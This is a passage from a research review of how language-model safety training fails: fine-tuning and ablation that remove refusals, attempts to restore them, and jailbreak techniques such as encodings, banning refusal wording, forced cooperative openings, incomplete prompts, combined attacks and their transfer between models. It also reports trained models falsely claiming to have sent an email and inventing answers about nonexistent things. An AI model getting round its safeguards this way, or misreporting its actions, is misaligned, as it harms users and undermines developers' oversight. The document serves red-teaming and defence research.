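Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the weakened models still recognized forbidden requests by asking them to rate how far each request broke policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. After reinforcement learning, both models gave ratings much like those of the originals, so they would answer requests that they rated as ones to refuse. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings collapsed in both models. Ablation had an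 intermediate effect on Qwen and almost none on Llama.

The collapse may come from a general loss of competence rather than one specific to judgments about harm. Both supervised models scored below 25% on following instructions, and a model that has become bad at following instructions will probably be bad at rating requests too. Badly formatted replies can't explain the result, because Kabir and Tiganj took the ratings from the probabilities of the possible answers.

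They then tried adding a short reminder to each request, which told the model to consider whether answering would be safe. If a model still recognises harm, such a reminder might restore some of its caution. These are the average harmfulness scores on AdvBench, where 5 is the most harmful:

| Model | Training | Without reminder | With reminder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
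| | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the reminder restrains models trained by reinforcement learning much more than supervised ones, whose response they call negligible. This holds for only one of the two models, Qwen. For Llama, the two scores fell by about the same amount, and the supervised model ended up slightly less harmful. The supervised Llama was badly damaged, though, so its score may have fallen because it handled the longer prompt poorly rather than because it became more cautious.

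The last test was whether restoring the refusal direction would restore refusal. For each request, Kabir and Tiganj measured how far the original model's activations extend along the direction *r* and set the weakened model's activations to match:

*h*″ = *h*′ + *λ*(*c* − *c*′)*r*.

Here *h*′ is the weakened model's activations, *c* and *c*′ are the original and weakened components along *r*, and *λ* sets the strength of the repair. In the earlier two-number example of ablation, *r* was (0.6, 0.8) and the edit turned (6, 4) into (1.92, −1.44), reducing the component along *r* from 6.8 to 0. With *λ* = 1, the repair adds back 6.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.08, 5.44) and recovers (6, 4) exactly. A real network has many layers, and a change in one affects those after it, so the recovery is less exact.

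This repair worked well on the ablated models, partly on those trained by reinforcement learning and hardly at all on those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The first result is unsurprising, since the repair restores exactly what ablation removed. After reinforcement learning, activations for harmful and harmless requests still differed along the original refusal direction, much more than after supervised fine-tuning, but restoring the full component only partly restored refusal. The training must therefore have changed something else, perhaps how later layers respond to the direction. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have changed the models so broadly that no adjustment along one direction could reverse it. The higher learning rate may have contributed to this.

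The repair is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a remedy, because it needs the original model's activations for every request. Liu and colleagues tried to restore refusal by training instead, reusing the same 64 requests with the scores reversed so that refusals scored highest. On a Llama 3 8B that harmful reinforcement learning had already weakened, the attack success rate barely changed, from 96.9% to 96.5%, while average accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 80.9% to 52.9%. The same procedure did make a different model safe, one that had never had dedicated safety training. Zhang and colleagues had more success with other methods, but their repairs were still only partial and often reduced the models' abilities somewhat.

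### Invented compliance

Training a model never to turn down a request can also teach it to claim things it cannot do. Kabir and Tiganj found that models trained by reinforcement learning would say they had completed actions for which they had no tools. They also asked the models about things that do not exist and measured how often the models accepted the premise and made up information:

| Model | Original | Ablated | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
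|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 75.5% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 12.5% | 98.3% | 97.0% |

After either kind of training, Llama invented an answer almost every time, up from about one time in six. Ablation did not have this effect on Llama, but it did make Qwen somewhat worse. When asked to send an email, the ablated Qwen falsely claimed to have sent one. The scoring may explain the effect of reinforcement learning, because a judge that rewards compliance gives a low score to "I can't do that" whether the model means that it is not allowed to or not able to.

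Further training can separate the two meanings again. Kabir and Tiganj trained the models a little more, rewarding them for reporting when they could not complete a request. The share of invented answers fell to 78.8% for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama. On the pooled HarmBench and BabyBLUE prompts, compliance fell only from 74.4% to 73.6% for Qwen and from 80.7% to 75.6% for Llama. Llama now invented answers less often than the original model had, but it complied with harmful requests almost as often as it had before this extra training.

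Halloran found a related problem in summaries of long conversations. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41.2 percentage points across the six models, while ablation lowered it by 1.7. A red team that tests a model weakened by training may therefore collect fabricated answers that look like dangerous help, which makes its findings harder to score.

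### From one category to the rest

Training on a single kind of forbidden request can create a broad weakness, even if the trainer wants a limited one. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to train models on eight examples from one category at a time, then tested each model on 16 categories. The six training categories included privacy, deception, and violence and extremism. Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 out of 5 and was only slightly higher in the category used for training. The main exception was the models trained on privacy requests, where the weakness spread less broadly.

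Models trained on different categories also had activations more like one another's than like the original model's. This suggests that each small training set weakened something shared by many kinds of refusal. By contrast, Joad and colleagues' single-category ablations left most of Gemma 2's refusals in place, though the models and measures differ.

Russinovich and colleagues found that training on their single request about disinformation had an even wider effect. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate from 13% to 93% on a benchmark with 44 categories, and rates were high across the categories. Zhang and colleagues' four models began with different strong and weak categories, but most of these differences disappeared after harmful fine-tuning succeeded. The researchers suspect that the remaining pattern came from the training data. If so, a red team could learn little from a target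 made this way about where the original model was weak.

A trainer can limit this spread by also including examples of refusal. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply when a request contained a secret trigger and to refuse otherwise. The resulting model's answers received the top harmfulness score for 63.3% of forbidden requests with the trigger and 4.2% of those without it.

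## Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Ordinary chat models also fail to refuse on particular inputs, much like the model that Qi and colleagues trained to obey a secret trigger, though no one intended them to. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for these failures that researchers still use.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training give a chat model different objectives. *Competing objectives* is a failure in which the model's training to follow instructions or continue text outweighs its training to refuse. *Mismatched generalization* is a failure in which safety training did not cover a kind of input that the model can otherwise handle. Such inputs are likely to exist because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does.

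Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A customer asks for the murderer's name, and the assistant refuses. The customer then asks for a summary with exactly one sentence for each of the twenty chapters. Refusing would now mean disobeying an ordinary instruction, and after nineteen sentences the most natural continuation is a twentieth. If the assistant gives away the ending, the cause is competing objectives. Another customer asks in Welsh for the murderer's name. The model learned Welsh in pretraining, but the bookshop's examples of refusals were all in English, so if the assistant answers, the cause is mismatched generalization.

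A rough formula shows why the direct request still fails. For an input *x*, write *s*(*x*) for the push towards refusing and *c*(*x*) for the push towards answering, and suppose that the model refuses whenever

*s*(*x*) > *c*(*x*).

Say a direct request has *s* = 5 and *c* = 2. An input that exploits competing objectives might raise *c* to 6, and one that exploits mismatched generalization might lower *s* to 1. The model answers both inputs but still refuses the direct request, because its values haven't changed. Removing a model's refusals instead brings *s* close to zero for nearly every input, including the direct request. A natural weakness is a set of inputs for which *c* exceeds *s* although the developer wanted the model to refuse.

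Nobody has measured these two quantities, and a real model's behavior may not depend on them so simply. The formula also doesn't establish whether a jailbreak weakens the same internal signal that ablation deletes. Answering that question requires studies of activations.

### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started with 32 forbidden requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Developers had used examples like these in safety training, so getting the models to answer them should have been hard. The researchers tried 30 methods, including controls, and labelled every output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so their rates measure how often the models answered instead of refusing, not how useful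 the answers were for causing harm.

The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Input | Failure mode | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | None (control) | 3 | 0 |
| Asks for a cooperative opening phrase | Competing objectives | 22 | 0 |
| Asks for a neutral greeting instead | None (control) | 6 | 0 |
| Forbids the usual wording of refusals | Competing objectives | 25 | 16 |
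| Encourages that wording instead | None (control) | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the request in a text encoding | Mismatched generalization | 34 | 38 |
| Combines these three attacks | Both | 56 | 66 |
| Combines them with further constraints on style and format | Both | 94 | 81 |

The controls are the best evidence for the competing-objectives explanation. They keep the general form of the attack but remove the part that should counteract refusal, and the attack then mostly fails. The counts are small, though, since 22% of 32 requests is seven and 6% is two.

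For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. Wei and colleagues then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests written by GPT-4. Both GPT-4 and Claude had refused these requests in plain form, so any success would be a jailbreak in the strict sense. At least one of the three methods worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

Claude's defense against role-playing attacks was narrow. The best such attack worked on 75% of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and on none for Claude, which refused even a harmless request set inside a role play. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse that kind of input, but other kinds of attack still worked.

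### Will larger models fix it?

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will close neither gap. For competing objectives, they point to the quantity that reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises. In the version behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT, it has roughly the form

*R* − *βD* − *γL*,

where *R* is the score for answers that people prefer, *D* is the distance that the model has moved from its starting point, and *L* is its error at predicting pretraining text. The weights *β* and *γ* set how much the last two count. Safety enters only through *R*, so even safety training trades it off against the habits of pretraining. A larger model makes the same trade. This shows that the objectives can conflict, but not that refusal must lose on any particular input, since a developer can reward refusals more heavily or supply more examples of them.

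On mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model understands more kinds of input, and safety training then has to cover all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the encoded requests, because it mostly could not read them (91% of its outputs were unclear). GPT-4 could read many of them and answered 34%. Role playing worked less often on GPT-4 (75%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%). The two models also differed in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter cannot block an encoded request that it cannot read.

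These scores are out of date. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 requests, first in plain form and then inside known kinds of jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a far smaller increase than in 2023. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because they recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it whatever it contained. Eight models are too few to establish that size has an effect, but the result counts against the idea that larger models are generally easier to jailbreak.

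The strongest commercial systems also resist many known techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques and tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of them. They defined a universal jailbreak as a combination that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and safeguards outside the model may explain some of the resistance. These results don't contradict Wei and colleagues, whose claim was about scale by itself.

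### Repairs that do not spread

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied a conflict between refusing and finishing a sentence. They gave open models 210 harmful questions, both in complete form and with the question mark replaced by the beginning of an answer. These beginnings fell into nine categories, such as phrases that introduce a method, a numbered step, an example or a correction. A refusal fits naturally after a question mark, but after one of these beginnings it would have to interrupt a sentence.

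Across the models, incomplete prompts succeeded more often than complete ones. The size of the gap depended on whether the researchers used the chat format, the markers that show a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | Format | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain text | 32.9 | 57.9 |
| | Chat format | 16.7 | 18.2 |
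| Qwen3 4B | Plain text | 24.3 | 32.6 |
| | Chat format | 42.4 | 65.5 |

In the chat format, Qwen's gap grew but Llama's almost disappeared, perhaps because the markers end the user's turn and the model no longer treats the sentence as text to continue. Both models also answered many complete questions, and those successes are not jailbreaks because the model never refused the direct request.

The judge used a lenient threshold, counting any answer with a harmfulness score above zero (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a success. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the overall rates fell from 26.4% and 38.4% to 13.8% and 25.0%, but the gap between them barely changed. In a separate check on Llama with one category of beginning, human judges found success rates of 24.8% for complete prompts and 47.1% for incomplete ones, compared with 32.9% and 63.3% from the usual judge.

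Models often refused only after finishing the harmful sentence, as one would expect from competing objectives.

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness by training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 incomplete prompts paired with immediate refusals. The prompts had only three kinds of ending: a bare comma, a phrase that introduces an example, and a phrase that introduces a method. Of these, Llama became clearly more resistant only to phrases that introduce a method. Among the endings not used in training, it became much more resistant only to numbered steps, and for most its vulnerability changed little or increased. The same training made Qwen3 4B produce harmful answers more often. Kim and colleagues suspect that Llama learned to react to a distinctive phrase, and that phrases introducing an example were too common to be a useful signal.

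The experiment used one training recipe on two small models, and broader training might generalize further. It still shows both failure modes in a single weakness. The prompts work because models tend to finish a sentence, and the repair did not carry over because safety training generalizes narrowly.

### Defences that hold singly

The formula also suggests how a model could resist two attacks separately but fail when they are combined. Suppose one change to a direct request raises *c* from 2 to 4 and another lowers *s* from 5 to 3. The model refuses with only the first change, since 5 > 4, and with only the second, since 3 > 2. With both changes, the model answers because *c*, at 4, exceeds *s*, at 3.

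In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) looked for this effect in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote ten harmful requests in each of seven categories and combined a layout that contrasts good and bad answers, an expert role for the model, and a demand that the model rate its own answer.

| Elements | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
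|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast and role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

Shida and colleagues conclude that defences against individual attacks fail against combinations, but their evidence is thin. Every rate equals the number of categories divided by seven, so each row seems to rest on seven outcomes rather than 70. They also give no rate for the role alone, the self-rating alone or the direct requests, so only one of the three elements can be compared with the combinations.

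Some arithmetic shows how far the results go. Suppose that self-rating alone succeeds no more often than self-rating with a role, which is 3/7. If self-rating and contrast worked independently, at least one of them would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 1/7)(1 − 3/7) = 25/49,

or about 51%. That is between three and four categories, and Shida and colleagues found five. This hints that the elements strengthen each other, but a difference of one or two categories could easily be chance. A role can also make a model more cautious, as it did Claude v1.3, in which case self-rating alone might account for nearly the whole effect.

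The same check gives mixed results on the 2023 data. If the three single attacks in the earlier table had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 61% of requests for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude. Their combination succeeded on 56% and 66%. Independence is only a rough benchmark because some requests are easier than others. Combining the attacks clearly beat using any one of them, but it beat the expected success rate of trying them one after another only on Claude.

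### Inputs that resist sorting

Researchers still classify jailbreaks by these two failure modes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, divides them into those that exploit competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalization. But many inputs do not fit the division well.

An input that uses both weaknesses is hard to classify. In the example where *c* rises to 4 and *s* falls to 3, undoing either change restores the refusal, so neither is the main cause. Maple and colleagues assign every attack to exactly one of 17 mechanisms, whichever is dominant. A benchmark needs a rule like this to avoid counting an attack twice, but for inputs like this one the choice of mechanism is a convention. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and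 colleagues, 2025) instead puts mixed attacks in a separate group, which includes Wei and colleagues' work. This describes the attacks more accurately but gives developers little guidance on which part of a mixture to fix.

Peláez-González and colleagues also add a group for *adversarial robustness*, the tendency of neural networks to behave very differently after small changes to an input. The standard example is the machine-optimised suffix, an often meaningless string that a program finds by trial and adjustment and attaches to a forbidden request. Mismatched generalization explains this attack poorly, because the request itself stays in plain language, which safety training does cover. Competing objectives explains it better than it first seems to, since the program often searches for a string that makes the model begin with a cooperative phrase. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost)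 Free!* (2025) accordingly classifies attacks found by such a search under competing objectives.

The disagreement is partly about what to classify. Peláez-González and colleagues want to sort attacks by the flaw in the model, but their robustness group includes readable paraphrases found by automated search, while persuasive rewordings go under competing objectives, even though both may affect the model in the same way. The difference between the robustness group and mismatched generalization is also one of degree, since it depends on whether safety training covered a kind of input too thinly for refusals to be robust or missed it altogether.

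Researchers can classify even a simple attack differently. Wei and colleagues classify asking the model to open with a cooperative phrase as competing objectives, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify inserting such a phrase directly into the model's reply as mismatched generalization. Inserting the phrase requires more access, but the explanation is much the same, since a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

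Attacks spread over a long conversation are even harder to classify. Someone might move step by step from an innocent subject to a forbidden one, so that each message looks like a small extension of the last. The model may continue because a refusal would clash with its earlier replies, or because its safety training contained few long conversations. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports results for attacks over several turns under both headings. Wei and colleagues left such attacks as an open question, and the MLCommons benchmark excludes them. A control in the style of the 2023 study could help, with an equally long conversation about something unrelated placed before the final request. If refusal weakens just as much, length is the likelier cause; otherwise, the gradual approach matters.

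Other researchers have replaced the two modes with more groups or fewer. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, which include goal-conflicting attacks and encodings along with persuasion, impersonation and others. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats every jailbreak as a failure of *invariance*, in which the model's response changes when a request's surface form changes but its harmful intent does not. This view avoids having to sort attacks into groups and suggests a fix, which is to train the model to give the same refusal to both versions of the request. But it does not explain why some surface changes work and others fail.

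### Prediction or hindsight

Wei and colleagues used the two modes to build most of their 30 methods, which is the best argument that the modes predict something. Their combination attacks worked on Claude, where the popular jailbreaks they took from the internet almost always failed. The controls also behaved as the modes would predict. So a red team can use the modes to choose what kinds of change to try.

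The two explanations are much less useful for predicting which change to a prompt will work. Swapping letters for similar-looking symbols should exploit mismatched generalization just as an encoding does, but it succeeded on only 9% of requests for GPT-4 and none for Claude. Researchers can always say afterwards that safety training generalized to one kind of input and not the other, but without a separate measure of how far it generalized, that explanation would fit any result.

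Kim and colleagues describe hypothetical phrasing as a disguise that makes it harder for a model's safeguards to tell a real request from an imagined one. In their tests, however, prompts with hypothetical phrasing were safer than complete questions. They suggest that such phrasing reframes the harmful content as a scenario, which makes the model less likely to give instructions. Both explanations are reasonable, but they predict opposite effects on safety.

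A developer can better predict where safety training will fail to generalize, because it can list the kinds of input its model can process, remove those the safety training covered, and test the rest. An outside red team must guess because it doesn't have the training data, and a guess that is right for one model may be wrong for another.

Timm and colleagues compared expert-guided search with random search. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two systems that had universal jailbreaks, experts found 385 and 231 of them in 500 combinations, while random search found 63 and 18 in 1,000. But across the ten pairings of these two systems with five dangerous fields, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the experts exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find different ones. However, the correlation is across fields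 such as chemistry and hacking, not kinds of input. Both searches also used the same 67 techniques, so the comparison does not establish whether an expert would find a kind of weakness that nobody had listed.

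## How narrow natural weaknesses are

Comparing the breadth of natural weaknesses and removed refusals requires measuring how a model's failures are spread over many inputs. An average attack success rate is not enough, because models with very different weaknesses can have the same average.

### The vulnerability profile

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *vulnerability profile* as the list (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) for a fixed set of *n* prompts. Each prompt is put to the model several times, and *v*ᵢ is the share of replies to prompt *i* that are not refusals. A weakness is global if it raises these rates by similar amounts for all prompts, including direct requests. It is narrow if the rates are high for a small share of the prompts and close to zero for the rest.

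Suppose a tester has ten attack templates and ten forbidden requests, which combine into 100 prompts. Model A answers each prompt 10% of the time. Model B always answers the ten prompts that use one template and always refuses the other 90. Both have an average non-refusal rate of 10%.

A tester who makes 20 attempts on Model A succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, whichever prompts they choose. On Model B, success depends on the choice of prompts. Twenty attempts with one randomly chosen template have a 10% chance of success, because only one of the ten templates works. Two attempts with each template are certain to include a success. On a model with no refusals left, the first attempt would almost always work with any prompt.

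The two models differ in the variance of their rates, which is 0 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B. When rates average *m*, their variance cannot exceed *m*(1 − *m*), which is also 0.09 here, so Model B's failures are as concentrated as its average allows. But the variance does not show which prompts a model fails on. A Model C that fails only on a different template has the same average and variance as Model B. The correlation between their profiles does distinguish them. It is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and −0.11 for Models B and C.

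All of these measures depend on the prompt set. If the set contained only the template that works on Model B, Model B's weakness would look global.

### Training the same model twice

Chang and colleagues asked whether training the same model twice would produce the same weaknesses. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models that includes one-billion-parameter models trained on 25 *data recipes*, each a source of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide has three pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same post-training, including safety training, with two further seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

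This made 150 models. Each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million replies across all the models. A separate model, WildGuard, judged which replies were refusals.

Twenty replies give only an estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To remove this noise, Chang and colleagues divide the measured correlation by

√(*ρ*ₐ*ρ*ᵦ),

where each *ρ* is one model's *reliability*. They find it by comparing the profile from half of the model's replies with the profile from the other half, then adjusting for the full 20. In one group of twelve models the reliabilities were about 0.945, so a measured correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984 and one of 0.767 becomes 0.81.

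Over all 25 recipes, the corrected correlation averaged 0.984 for two models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models with different data recipes. Changing the pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order in every recipe.

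Reusing the seed does not reproduce the weaknesses. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, but parallel computation on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable, so the weights differed from the first training step onward. Models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the figure for different runs than to that for a shared run.

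The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, and with a second judge, the run's share was larger than the recipe's. Still, they suggest that a developer could change a model's average non-refusal rate by choosing different data but would learn little about which prompts would work.

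Even so, the weaknesses are less narrow than Model B's. In twelve models built on the main data recipe, the average rate was 0.491 and the variance was 0.122, about half the largest variance possible for that average. A model that failed equally often on every prompt would have had a variance of only about 0.012, from sampling noise alone. On average, a model refused 11.6% of the prompts every time and never refused 8.5%. The failures were far from even, but they were spread over much of the prompt set. These models also answered about a quarter of plainly harmful requests, so some of their failures are not strictly jailbreaks.

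WildGuard also overestimates the non-refusal rates. Its average for all 150 models was 0.528, but two members of the team labelled a sample of replies by hand, and correcting for their labels lowers the average to 0.278. WildGuard detected nearly all the real non-refusals but misclassified many refusals, so only 53% of the replies it labelled as non-refusals were correct. The true profiles are therefore lower than the measured ones and may be narrower.

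Such mistakes could also inflate the correlation within a pretraining run, because two nearly identical models may write the same misleading reply. To check this, the team labelled 1,200 replies from four models. Without the correction for noise, their labels gave a correlation of 0.635 within a run and 0.479 between runs, a difference of 0.156. The judge's labels on the same replies gave a difference of 0.203. The effect is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

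It is also unclear how the effect changes with scale. The difference between the two correlations was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Chang and colleagues had predicted a steady decline, but the difference rose slightly before falling. Models in commercial use are far larger, and repeating the experiment at that scale would mean paying for several full pretraining runs of the same model.

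### What carries over in a search

About a third of the jailbreak prompts combined one of 300 forbidden requests with one of 91 attack templates. A red team could rank the templates on one model and try the best one on another. The same template was best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in their post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that came from different pretraining runs on the same data.

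Some of these changes are noise. Each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts, so a few lucky replies can change the winner. The same template wins 67% of the time when the pretraining run stays the same. A new run adds further disagreement, but 27% agreement is still far above the 1% expected from choosing randomly among 91 templates.

Three other measures show what a tester could carry from one model to another:

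| Measure | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that works at least nine times in ten on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 percentage points over another is reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Success of one model's best tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

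The second row shows that a ranking from one model can be unreliable. About a quarter of leads of 10 to 20 points reversed on another run. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.05% within a run.

The last row is much more encouraging for the tester, because the strongest prompts from one model lost only about 7% of their success on a different run. Both results can hold because several templates may work well on both models but rank differently. A tester who needs only one working jailbreak can start with whatever worked on another model, but finding out which attack works best, or how many work, requires testing the model itself.

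The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest match among 75 models with the other post-training seed. The match came from the right run every time, and still did in 98% of cases when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of a held-out run in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected from guessing.

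### How much is shared

A correlation of 0.811 is high by most standards, so these results also support emphasizing how much the runs have in common. A linear prediction from one run's profile accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in another's (0.811 squared is 0.66), and for 61% even across data recipes. A typical prompt had about a 22% chance of working at least nine times in ten, but if it did so on one model, the chance for a model from another run rose to 61%. Results from one model are therefore useful to a red team testing another.

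Much of this agreement comes from general differences in difficulty. Some templates are strong on most models, and some requests are easy to get answered. To separate these effects, Chang and colleagues wrote the rate for template *t* and request *q* as

*v*(*t*, *q*) = *a*(*t*) + *b*(*q*) + *e*(*t*, *q*),

where *a* is the template's general strength, *b* is how easily the request gets an answer, and *e* is what remains for that particular combination. They estimated *a* and *b* separately for each model and compared only the remainders. For different runs on the same data, the correlation on these prompts fell from 0.77 to 0.42. Within a run, it stayed at 0.95. So a tester can learn from one model that a template is generally strong, but learns much less about the particular requests for which it will do unusually well or badly.

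Few prompts worked on every model. Of the 3,212 prompts, 4.7% worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models built on the main data recipe. Across all 150 models, the share was 0.4%, or about 13 prompts. The share falls as the group grows because one resistant model is enough to exclude a prompt.

The pretraining run matters this much only while the safety training stays the same. The researchers also replaced the safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning with other public data and trained three of the base models again. Two models built on the same run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, well below the correlation between different runs that shared their safety data. The researchers had predicted it would be higher.

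Most of the drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection that had also supplied part of the original safety data. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the 91 templates. This fits the view that safety training protects a model mainly against inputs similar to the safety data. Different developers use different safety data, so attacks found on one company's model may transfer worse than 0.779 suggests, especially if the other company trained against them and the first did not.

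### Transfer between model families

Models from different developers share weaknesses to varying degrees. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs and sampled ten replies to each. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An input's *strength* on a model was its average score, and the input counted as a success if any reply scored at least 0.5.

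For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well an input's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen input that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 means strength on the first model predicts success on the second no better than chance.

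They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models had 50 of the 100 neighbours in common for every prompt, the score would be 50/150, or one-third.

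Jailbreak strength was a good predictor of transfer for every pair of models with highly similar representations. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that shared weaknesses are limited to small models.

The comparison alone doesn't establish that similar representations cause transfer. Several of the 20 models are successive releases from the same developer, so they may share safety training as well as representations. An experiment by Angell and colleagues addresses part of this objection. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, while also training the imitator on its own refusals of harmful ones. The two models' representations became more similar, and jailbreaks from the imitator worked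 better on the original. The imitator wasn't trained on the original's answers to harmful requests, so it could not have copied the original's failures directly.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work because of a flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalize. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may leave similar gaps in two models because they represent text similarly. Angell and colleagues also did not compare repeated pretraining runs of one model, so it is unclear whether their similarity score would predict the differences that Chang and colleagues found.

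*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how text attacks can transfer between models with quite different internals. One network turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and produces the output *w* · *φ*(*x*). A second network uses the representation *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, for an invertible matrix *Q*. *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ cancel in the second network's output, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input has the same effect on both.

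By contrast, a change *δ* to the representation itself alters the first network's output by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · *Qδ*. If *Q* is a random rotation in 2,000 dimensions, the best attack of a given size on the first network has, on average, less than 2% as large an effect on the second, and is equally likely to push the output in either direction.

Real models don't compute identical functions, so even text attacks transfer unreliably. Gupta and colleagues searched for attack suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The models can also process images, but the test used only text. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model. Attacks showed some sign of transferring better between models built on the same language model, as expected from the results on shared pretraining runs. Attacks that inserted learned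 vectors in place of words mostly failed to transfer at all.

### Ablation and the rest of the profile

Chang and colleagues tested ablation, which changes a model's representation, on twelve models built on the main data recipe. They computed a separate refusal direction for each model. Ablating this direction raised the average non-refusal rate on 1,240 plainly harmful prompts from 0.264 to 0.941. The rate rose in all twelve models, by a factor of between 2.8 and 4.3. For comparison, they ablated a random direction in three of the models, which changed the rate by at most 0.025. In five of the twelve models, no candidate direction passed all the usual checks, so the researchers dropped the check that limits changes to harmless answers.

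This shows that ablation makes the models answer direct requests. The only evidence for the rest of the profile is that the average rate across the jailbreak prompts rose from 0.489 to 0.963. The researchers don't report the ablated models' rates for each prompt, so it is unclear which prompts the models still refused.

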